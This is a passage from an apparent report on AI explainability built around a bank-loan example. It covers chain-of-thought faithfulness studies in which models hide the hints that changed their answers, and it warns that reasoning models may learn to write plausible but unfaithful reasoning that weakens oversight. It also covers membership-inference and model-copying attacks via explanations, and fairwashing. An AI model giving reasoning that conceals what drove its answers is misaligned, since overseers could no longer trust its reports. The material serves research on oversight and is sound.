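If 50 answers switch and the working mentions the hint in 20 of them, the score is 40%. In the other 30, the model argues for C without mentioning the hint that apparently changed its answer.

Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Its Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of the cases where it had used them, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39%. According to the account of earlier tests in *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured as well as on the model, so it would be unwise to quote 39% as DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness in general.

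Comparisons within one test are safer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than models not trained to reason. Where the mention appears also matters, because a bank customer would normally see only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares that answer with the model's working.

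The problem also occurs without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again with the rivers swapped, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments is then a poor guide to what produced the answer. Reasoning models did better here too, but were not entirely faithful.

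In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, responded to the pessimistic findings by arguing that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful". A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, so it is not surprising that its written reasoning often leaves the hint out. If a task is too hard to do without intermediate steps, the model has to write at least some of them, and a reader can learn a good deal from them. This seems right, and it limits what the hint test can show. A low score is a good reason not to trust the written reasoning when the suspected influence is simple, such as a branch manager's note in the loan file that reads "I'd turn this one down", but it is weaker evidence about a long calculation.

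### What happens when people use explanations

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Four groups had help from a model that used either two features or eight, and they saw either how it weighted those features or only its prediction. A fifth group had no model. The predictions were the same in all four versions of the model, except for one unusual apartment, so any difference in behaviour between those four groups had to come from the presentation.

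People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model as a black box. Following it more closely would have made them more accurate.

The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its estimate for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see this figure corrected the error less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and typical US prices, gave the same result. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference essentially disappeared.

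Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, examined whether explanations help people and AI do better together than either does alone. Many earlier studies had reported that explanations help, but in those studies the AI was much better than the people. In one, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75%, and the AI alone 87%. The explanations may have helped, but using the AI alone would have given the most accurate results.

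Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge the tone of beer reviews or book reviews, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people in each condition completed the task. For the beer reviews, accuracy was as follows:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
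| People who see the AI's answer and its confidence | 89% |
| People who also see the words behind the AI's answer | 88% |

Working together clearly helped, but the explanations brought no significant further improvement on any of the three tasks, even when a human expert had written them. The averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations generally made people more accurate when the AI was right and, for the beer reviews and the logic questions, less accurate when it was wrong. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer in either case. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance. A bank that measured only how often its loan officers agreed with the model, or how much they liked the explanations, could mistake overreliance for success.

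Some designs seem to reduce overreliance, though the evidence for each is limited:

- **Point out unusual cases.** This closed the gap in the apartment study, but someone has to know which cases are unusual.
- **Ask for the person's own estimate first.** In the third apartment experiment people did this, and those who saw the model's workings corrected its errors better than in the first two. This is a comparison between experiments, so other differences may have contributed.
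- **Argue for the alternative when the AI is unsure.** Bansal and colleagues tried showing reasons for the two likeliest answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with it less in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Both studies used online workers who had little at stake. An experienced loan officer might spot more errors, or might be more rushed.

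### Choosing a measure

McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, found that fairness has the most developed measures and that surveys of the other EU requirements, transparency among them, offer few. A bank therefore can't look up the standard test for an explanation. It has to decide what the explanation is for and test that:

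| Purpose | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Tell an applicant what to change | Run the model with the change and see whether the decision differs |
| State the reasons for a refusal | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with the comparison group and any grouping of inputs stated |
| Find out whether a model uses a suspicious input | Vary that input directly, on many cases |
| Choose a tool for explaining images | The randomisation check first, then deletion with retraining |
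| Decide whether to trust a language model's stated reasons | The hint test, with hints like the influences that cause concern |
| Help loan officers decide | Their accuracy with and without explanations, counted separately for right and wrong advice |

This table omits the number of parameters, which Siebert and colleagues' quality model uses as an example measure of interpretability, because a parameter count doesn't show whether people can see the parameters or make better decisions with them. In the apartment study, the visible and hidden versions of the two-feature model had the same number of parameters, yet people could predict the visible version much better. That version was also the easiest model to predict, but people were no better at catching its mistakes.

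A count can still serve as a warning that a model is too large to follow. To measure interpretability itself, the bank could show its loan officers 20 past applications, ask them what the model decided in each case, and record how often they are right.

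## Does explainability cost accuracy or capability?

If a bank's loan officers can't predict what its model will decide, the bank could switch to a model they can understand. Many engineers would expect the new model to make more mistakes. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines also warn that making a system more explainable may reduce its accuracy, and vice versa.

In 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, published a chart showing accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart appeared in a call for proposals for its explainable AI programme and helped to spread the idea that explainable models are less accurate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reprints the chart and objects that it has no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also doubts that any fair experiment would produce such a curve,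 since it would be odd to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 and attribute the difference in accuracy to explainability.

### Why a readable model is often available

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls the trade-off a myth for most tabular data, meaning rows and columns in which each column has a clear meaning, such as income or debts. She argues that many different models usually fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is probably readable. The set of nearly best models is known as the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event:

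R = { f : error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε }

Here ε is the extra error the bank would accept. The five versions of the loan model that differed only in their random seed had error rates between 8.4% and 9.1%. If ε is one percentage point, all five belong to the set, even though they disagreed about the applicant.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains why a Rashomon set should contain simple models. It treats each model as a point, with similar models close together, and assumes that every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ. If 20 non-overlapping balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set, each ball contains a simple model, so the set contains at least 20 simple models.

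Most of the argument depends on that supposition. It is plausible for loans, where a few thresholds can approximate most sensible lending policies, but much less so for photos, where no short list of rules about single pixels comes close to recognising a dog. As a rule of thumb for a new dataset, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms. If they perform about equally well, the set of accurate models is probably large, and a readable one is worth looking for.

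Rudin adds that readability can even improve accuracy. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about the data, and correcting these helped far more than changing the algorithm. She also cites a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to predict defaults with a black box (a model too complicated or secret to follow) and then explain it. Readable models did just as well, and an additive model from her group won a prize.

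### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin's best-known example concerns recidivism, here meaning that someone is arrested again within two years. Some US courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool that takes more than 130 factors into account. From data on Broward County in Florida, an algorithm called CORELS produced this model:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
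3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With the penalty per rule (λ) set to 0.005, each additional rule has to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that rule lists learned with this penalty had an average accuracy of 66.5% over ten test sets, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Accuracy varied between test sets by nearly two points for both, so the half-point lead is weak evidence that the rule lists are more accurate, but they were evidently no worse.

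Clerks are also less likely to make a mistake when filling in the short list. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

The example is weaker evidence about complexity than it appears, because it compares a public model with a secret one. Experts designed COMPAS rather than training it on data, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. Both models also get a third of the cases wrong, perhaps because the available data don't predict arrests well. If so, a more complicated model would improve accuracy little.

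Readable models of similar accuracy can also find very different patterns in the same data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) shows this with three additive models trained on recidivism data. Each model correctly shows how it makes its own predictions, but a reader who took any one of them as an explanation of why people reoffend could easily be misled.

### Additive models against boosted trees

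Broader comparisons partly support Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off. In a study of nearly 100 datasets, described in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, a more explainable model lost no accuracy on almost 70% of the datasets but lost some on the other 30% or so.

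A stricter test is TabArena, a public benchmark that ranks methods on 51 tabular datasets. The strongest additive model on it is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, usually with a few terms for pairs of inputs. XGBoost is a popular program for boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, often until there are hundreds. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the scores as of October 2026:

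| Model | All 51 datasets | 38 classification | 13 regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 1,268 | 1,105 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,336 | 1,340 | 1,422 |
| Kumo-Tabular, untuned | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |

These are Elo ratings, as in chess. If one method is rated D points above another, it should win on a share of datasets equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

XGBoost's 116-point lead means it should beat the EBM on about 66% of datasets. The figure is 60% for classification (sorting cases into classes such as "repays" and "defaults") and 86% for regression (predicting amounts such as house prices). One likely reason for such losses is that additive models miss effects that depend on many inputs at once, a weakness that *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also points out.

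Elo ratings don't measure the size of each win, and many of these wins must have been narrow. On average, the best method for each dataset had 21% less error than the EBM and 18% less than XGBoost. So if the bank is choosing between these two models, it would probably lose little accuracy by picking the more readable EBM.

The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with Rudin's argument. Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a large neural network already trained on many tables. It takes the bank's past records and the new application as input and makes a prediction without further training. At these ratings, it should beat the EBM on about 99% of datasets. The best method for each dataset had only 4% less error than Kumo-Tabular. Rudin wrote in 2018 that algorithms differ little on tabular data, and a leaderboard in *TabArena* (2025) still had a neural network only 37 points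 ahead of the best boosted trees. By October 2026, the best foundation model led the same boosted trees by 547 points. Choosing a readable model therefore now means giving up accuracy even on tables, at least for organisations that would otherwise use the newest models.

An average over 51 datasets doesn't show how much accuracy the bank would lose on its own data. The bank would also have to try several readable models, because Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* and found no stable ranking for classification. Rudin proposes requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This seems a sensible minimum, because it would replace a general belief about trade-offs with a measurement, and a regulator could ask whether the gain in accuracy justified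 using a black box.

### Does a readable model help its users?

The debate usually assumes that people understand readable models better. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested this assumption, along with accuracy, on two public-policy tasks: finding students at risk of failing so that schools can offer them tutoring, and finding expensive houses for tax assessors to inspect. In both tasks, there were only enough tutors or inspectors for 25% of the students or houses.

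| | Best black box | Best readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students: accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Students: precision in the top 25% | 77% | 77% |
| Houses: accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Houses: precision in the top 25% | 85% | 78% |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong on the list. If each model flagged 1,000 houses for inspection, 850 of the black box's flags would be correct, compared with 780 of the readable model's. The one-point gap in overall accuracy hides this difference because most houses are easy to classify and the assessors only care about the top of the list. However, the readable models were a decision tree and several linear models, and a modern additive model might have narrowed the gap.

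Bell and colleagues then recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each saw one black box and one readable model, and tried to predict an output and name the most important input. The results did not differ significantly between the two kinds of model, and people found the readable ones more confusing. When shown a decision tree, they often named the input at the top as the most important, whether or not it was.

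This result is a good reason not to assume that people will understand a published diagram, but it doesn't show that black boxes are just as explainable. Every participant saw a list of the inputs that mattered most overall, which revealed a good deal about the black box. Each person also did each task only once per model. The black box in this part of the study was a random forest, whose precision on houses was 78%, the same as the decision tree's. The model with the seven-point lead was XGBoost, which the participants never saw. An auditor with a week to study a readable model might also learn much more from it than a volunteer with ten minutes.

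### When proven accuracy matters more

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for putting accuracy ahead of explainability. He argues that medicine has always relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because a theory of the disease implied that this would prevent its return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. London says that if a black box detects more disease than a readable model, a general preference for the readable one will lead to more deaths. He would approve each system only for the tasks on which careful tests have shown it to be accurate.

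A well-known pneumonia case shows where the two sides disagree. A neural network predicted that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die of pneumonia. The prediction was correct because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home might have killed some of them. The researchers chose a less accurate model that let them see and correct the asthma effect. London replies that the network accurately predicted deaths under normal care and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different purpose.

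London is right about the mistake, but someone has to notice it. A test on the hospital's old records would not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. London's remedy includes prospective trials, which follow new patients and compare the system with standard care. These could reveal the problem, but they are slow and expensive, whereas a doctor who reads the model might spot the odd asthma effect in minutes. London's argument is strong where good trials exist, but Rudin's is stronger where a hospital has only a high score on old data. How much the system decides by itself also matters. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

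London's argument is harder to apply to the bank. A hospital can usually find out whether a diagnosis was right, but the bank can't check its refusals this way, so it can't fully prove that its model is accurate. The applicant also wants a reason she can dispute, and accuracy doesn't give her one.

### Images and language

Rudin claims less about image recognition, because deep neural networks are far better at it than older methods. Her main example is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photo with typical parts from its training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It was about as accurate as the network it was based on. A person can see which parts it matched and how much each match counted, but a deep network still computes how similar two heads are, and nobody can follow that step. No model that people can follow from start to finish performs comparably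 to deep networks on images or language.

OpenAI has tried to make a language model's internal steps simpler. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each artificial neuron then has only a few connections, which are easier to trace. They measured the trade-off as follows:

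1. **Capability** was how well the model predicted the next token of code.
2. **Simplicity** came from 20 small tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, software removed as much of the model as it could while the rest still did the task well. What remained is called a circuit, and fewer connections meant a simpler one.

At equal capability, the circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary one. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside a circuit at its average activity, but it did badly when they removed only the circuit.

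Another circuit counted nested brackets by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause errors, which it did. Ordinary models of similar capability made the same errors, so studying a readable model can sometimes reveal a weakness in an unreadable one.

For a model with a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits simpler and the predictions worse. Larger models had simpler circuits and made better predictions, but sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Each of the three circuits they studied closely also took a researcher about a day of work to understand.

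Later work has extended the method without removing this limit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult, and training them still takes much more computing power. The trade-off is therefore large for language models.

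### Performance and readable reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, which offers another way to see how an answer came about. The safety of advanced AI depends increasingly on people's ability to audit, monitor and investigate it, according to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute's introduction to its May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*. For the report, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to map how this ability could weaken.

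A reasoning model's written steps could become harder to follow because their readability is partly a by-product of training. Developers often reward correct final answers, which doesn't require the intermediate steps to make sense to a person. Each written step also takes time and money, so developers have a reason to shorten the text. A model that did more of the calculation internally, without putting it into words, might be faster or more capable but would leave less to read. Rewarding clear reasoning is not a simple solution, since the model may learn to write text that looks clear but doesn't reflect how it reached the answer.

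This also affects METR's argument that written reasoning is informative when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate steps. The more steps a model can do internally, the fewer tasks will require written ones.

The size of this trade-off is much less certain than it is for tabular data, where an engineer can train both kinds of model in an afternoon and compare their errors. A fair test would need two versions of a large model that differ only in how readable their reasoning is. It would also need a way to measure how much that reasoning reveals that is broader than the hint test. Without this test, a developer who keeps a model's reasoning readable can't tell whether doing so reduces performance a lot or hardly at all.

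## When explanations conflict with privacy, security, fairness and trade secrets

Explanations can compromise more than accuracy. When the bank explains a refusal, it reveals information about its model, and sometimes about the 50,000 borrowers whose records it used for training. It may also be tempted to pick a reason that looks better than the real one, or to withhold its reasons as a trade secret.

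### Privacy

In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. Learning that a person once borrowed from a bank may do little harm, but if a model was trained only on patients who have one disease, the same attack would reveal a diagnosis.

Training tends to push the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to another, away from the training records. Far from the boundary, small changes to the inputs barely affect the output, so an explanation that uses the gradient consists of small numbers. An attacker can therefore guess that a person was in the training data if

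Var(φ) ≤ τ

where φ is the list of numbers in her explanation, Var measures how much they vary, and τ is a threshold that the attacker has to estimate.

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) used six datasets to test whether a model's explanations reveal if a record was in its training data. Half of the tested records were, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

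| Type of explanation | Did it reveal membership? |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes, for shopping and hospital-stay records with 600 and 6,170 inputs |
| Integrated Gradients and similar methods | Yes, somewhat less |
| LIME and SmoothGrad (an average of gradients around the input) | No better than guessing |
| Influential examples from the training data | Yes, with certainty for every record shown |

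The gradient attack failed on two datasets with far fewer inputs, 24 and 127. The models there were about as accurate on new records as on their training records, so the attack had little difference to exploit. The hospital-stay model was right on 98% of its training records but only 52% of new ones. The bank's model has few inputs, so it is probably at low risk from this attack if it is about as accurate on new applicants as on its training records. Attacks that combined the explanation with the model's predictions did no better than attacks that used the stronger of the two alone.

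Shokri and colleagues caution that LIME and SmoothGrad may protect privacy only because their explanations describe the model's treatment of real people less well. Both methods run the model on altered copies of the input, many of which are unlike any real record.

The clearest leak came from explanations that show the past records with the most influence on a decision, since a training record often has a strong influence on its own result. The researchers counted how many training records appeared in their own explanation when it listed five records:

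| Group | Hospital readmission data | Census income data |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63% | 21% |
| White | 62% | 21% |
| Black | 66% | 16% |
| Asian (in the census data, with Pacific Islanders) | 70% | 40% |
| Youngest age group | 100% (under 10) | 1% (under 20) |

Minorities were often more exposed, but not always. Almost nobody under 20 in the census data had a high income, so the model could predict their incomes without relying on any single record. The 100% figure for young children is rough because it comes from about four children in each training set. A bank can avoid this leak by never showing applicants other people's records.

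Counterfactual explanations can also reveal which records a model was trained on, because training records tend to need a larger change before the decision flips. *SoK*, a review of 25 studies (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), describes an attack by Pawelczyk and colleagues that uses the size of this change. On one set of credit data, the attack correctly flagged 5.13% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In several other tests, it performed close to random guessing.

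Such a flag is more reliable when a larger share of the people tested are borrowers. If an attacker tests a million people, including all 50,000 of the bank's borrowers, he flags about 2,565 borrowers and 9,500 other people, so nearly four in five flags are wrong. If he already knows that half of the people he tests are borrowers, about five in six flags are right.

The strongest defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record can affect the model much. In its strictest form, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the bank chooses ε. An attacker who wrongly flags 1% of outsiders as part of the training data can correctly flag at most e^ε percent of the borrowers in it, or 2.7% if ε is 1. Explanations computed only from the protected model have the same guarantee. An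 explanation that also uses raw records, for example to average borrowers for a Shapley baseline, needs separate protection.

Oksuz and colleagues report that practical versions of this defence can substantially damage both predictions and explanations. A less damaging option is to clip, mask or add noise to the explanation itself. *DeepLeak* (2026) adapts these measures to each type of explanation. The adapted measures reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95% on image models, and the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. But they offer no mathematical guarantee, and an attacker who can request the same explanation repeatedly may be able to average out the noise.

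None of this protects the applicant's own data, which were never in the training set. Suppose each £1,000 of debt adds one percentage point to the risk and the average borrower owes £5,000. Anyone who reads in her explanation that debt contributed +7 points can work out that she owes £12,000. Toma and Kikuchi showed that such reconstruction is exact for linear models with exact Shapley values, and Luo and colleagues demonstrated approximate versions on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The bank therefore has to protect a stored explanation as carefully as the application itself.

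### Copying the model

An explanation also reveals more about a secret model than a decision does, so the model can be copied with fewer queries. If the model is a weighted sum of its inputs, its gradient is the list of weights, and a single explanation that gives the gradient reveals all of them.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer. With gradients, the number of queries needed to copy the network grows only slightly faster than the number of hidden units and doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Without gradients, it also grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The proof assumes that the copier can choose any input and receive the exact output and gradient, and that no hidden unit's weights are a combination of the other units' weights.

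Their experiments didn't need the second assumption. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without them. For two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold, and the reduction nearly disappeared in one test where the copy had a different architecture from the original.

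SmoothGrad defeated the membership attack but made practically no difference to copying. A bank that has tested an explanation for one kind of leak can't assume that the explanation is safe from the other.

Banks may well send applicants counterfactuals, which show where the decision changes, though they don't usually send gradients. Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment by Aïvodji and colleagues on census income data, in which a model copied using 1,000 queries agreed with the original about 93% of the time. Khouna and colleagues have used counterfactuals to recover decision trees exactly. These attacks are hard to carry out by post because each refused applicant gets only one letter. An online eligibility checker that explains every answer would be a much easier target.

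The bank can defend against copying by limiting how many queries each person can make, but a copier can spread his queries over many identities, and honest customers lose the chance to explore their options. The bank can also give less precise figures. If an applicant would be approved with a debt of £8,230 and the bank tells him £8,000, the copier learns less about the boundary, but the applicant pays off £230 more than he had to. Adding a little noise to explanations may achieve nothing, since in one test it changed the accuracy of the copy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Withholding explanations only slows copying, because predictions alone are enough to train a copy.

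### Gaming the rules

Milli and colleagues mention another reason for secrecy: people who know a model's rules may game them and make its predictions less accurate. They don't measure this effect, and its size must depend on which rules the bank discloses.

Suppose the bank tells 100 refused applicants, each with a 23% risk of default, that paying off £4,000 of debt would lower their risk to 20%. If they all pay it off from their earnings, and if lower debt makes people more likely to repay, the bank can expect about 20 defaults. If they all borrow the £4,000 from relatives instead, the loans won't appear in any credit record, and the bank should still expect about 23 defaults.

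A bank has little reason to hide a rule that favors applicants who pay off their debts, because it should want them to do so. Gaming is a more serious concern for inputs that correlate with default but don't cause it. If people who apply late at night default more often and the bank discloses this, applicants will apply in the morning and be no more likely to repay. The bank could drop such inputs, though this may reduce accuracy somewhat. It could also check the remaining inputs against payslips and credit records, which takes staff time.

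### Fairness

A company can also use explanations to make an unfair model look fair, which researchers call fairwashing. *Fairwashing* (2019) showed on real-world datasets that this is possible with explanations of both whole models and single decisions, but it didn't show how often companies do it.

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with twice her income, and not mention that she would have got it as a member of the favoured group. She would then lose the chance to contest the discrimination.

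The reason in the letter can even be true. Suppose the loan model adds 5 percentage points to the risk of everyone in group B, and the applicant refused at 23% belongs to that group. Without those points, her risk would be 18% and she would get the loan. She would also get it if she owed £8,000 instead of £12,000. If the bank mentions only the debt, anyone who tests the explanation by running the model with a debt of £8,000 will find it correct.

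A refused applicant from group B could find evidence of discrimination by comparing their case with that of someone from group A who has the same finances and was approved. But the applicant never meets that person, and approved customers have no refusal letter to compare. A consumer group could collect cases, but it would need many. Suppose that, among people with similar finances, the bank refuses 30% of group B and 20% of group A. With 10 applicants from each group, the standard error of the gap is about 19 percentage points, so a 10-point gap could easily be chance. With 1,000 from each, it is about 2 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

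An outsider with access to the model could change only the applicant's group and see whether the score changes. This test works if the model uses group membership directly, but not if it relies on a stand-in such as postcode. Explanation tools can also mislead an auditor. Shokri and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues showing that a dishonest company can make a biased model appear fair in an audit that uses LIME.

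Two defences seem worthwhile despite their drawbacks. The bank can decide in advance how it will choose reasons, including the baseline and any grouping of inputs, and use that method for everyone. Some applicants will then get a less helpful reason than a person would have picked for them. A regulator can also compare refusal rates between groups, but this requires data on who belongs to which group. The bank may not have that data, and collecting people's ethnicity to check for discrimination creates a privacy risk.

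### Trade secrets and the right to an explanation

The leading European case on secrecy began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract for €10 a month. It refused because a credit agency's automated assessment had rated the customer, called CK in the court documents, as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. The information it did give her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

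A court in Vienna appointed an expert to decide what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert said this included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The court then referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU).

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that this is a genuine right to an explanation. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and what procedure and principles it applied to reach the result, so that she can contest it. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity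 of the system does not excuse the company from this duty.

The CJEU suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of a credit profile that shows how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The explanation must also cover the procedure "actually applied", so a plausible account of some other calculation doesn't satisfy the law.

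If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. The judgment doesn't allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

This seems a reasonable compromise, since the agency may keep its formula from CK but not from everyone. However, CK has to trust the authority to check what she can't see, and the process is slow. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but in February 2025 the case still had to go back to Vienna.

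The AI Act's right to an explanation overlaps with this one. The table follows the judgment and the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*:

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Fully automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions with such effects that rely on a listed high-risk system, even if a person makes them |
| Who must explain | Whoever controls the personal data; in CK's case, the credit agency | The deployer |
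| What to explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Trade secrets | An authority or court weighs them | The article has no rule of its own |

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right to an explanation. AlgoSoc argues that it may therefore have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. It could still matter where a loan officer makes the final decision, because the GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions. However, the GDPR can also cover some of these cases, since the CJEU held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it.

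*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the CJEU's reasoning should also guide the interpretation of Article 86. BEUC wants official guidelines under which deployers would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request and, if they refuse to explain, give their reasons within a short deadline.

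### Three explanations of one refusal

The bank doesn't have to choose one level of detail for everyone. For the applicant refused at 0.23, it could divide the information like this:

| Who | What the bank provides | What this version gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The data it used, her score and the cut-off, the main reasons compared with approved applicants, and two changes that would have led to approval | She can't check the formula or find out whether the bank treats her group worse |
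| Loan officer | The contribution of every input for this application, with a warning if the case is unusual | Some secrecy, since an officer could coach friends, and some independence, since explanations can encourage overreliance |
| Regulator | The stored model, the decision records, refusal rates by group, and the means to run tests | Secrecy towards the regulator and some of the borrowers' privacy; the public has to rely on the regulator's findings |

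The bank could tell the applicant in its letter that her short job history raised her risk the most, and that it would have approved the loan if she had owed £8,000. It should add the date and the model version, since the advice holds only for that version. It can leave out each factor's exact contribution, which she doesn't need and which would help someone copy the model.

The officer sees more, but only for applications assigned to him, and the bank logs each one he opens. This makes it harder for him to collect enough explanations to copy the model, but it also means he can't look up similar cases when he is unsure.

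Of the three, only the regulator can detect fairwashing. She can rerun the model to confirm the £8,000, compare the applicant with similar people in other groups, and check whether the bank chose its reasons by the same method for everyone. The bank can leave names and addresses out of the records it gives her, but she needs data on group membership, and rare combinations of age, job and postcode may still identify some borrowers.

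## Auditability: records, access and independence

Auditability depends on records, access, and the auditor's independence. A regulator can rerun the model that refused the applicant only if the bank has kept it, and she can compare the applicant with similar people only if the bank gives her access to its data. Her findings are worth little if the bank can edit them before anyone else reads them.

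### Reconstructing one refusal

Suppose an auditor picks the applicant's refusal at random from last year's decisions and tries to reconstruct it. He needs roughly these records:

| Record | Entry for this applicant | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Application as she sent it | Form, payslips, date | Whether the bank used her real details |
| Inputs the model received | Income £30,000, debt £12,000, 1 year in job | Whether the bank's software altered anything on the way |
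| Model version | Version 14, with its hash | Whether the stored model is the one that scored her |
| Score and cut-off | 0.23 against 0.20 | Whether the same inputs give the same score |
| Approval of the cut-off | Who chose 0.20, when and why | Who must answer for the human part of the decision |
| Loan officer's action | Confirmed after 8 seconds | Whether anyone really reviewed the case |
| Explanation and letter | Method, baseline, text sent | Whether the stated reasons follow from the method |
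| Training record | Dataset version, code, settings, seed | Where the model's behaviour came from |

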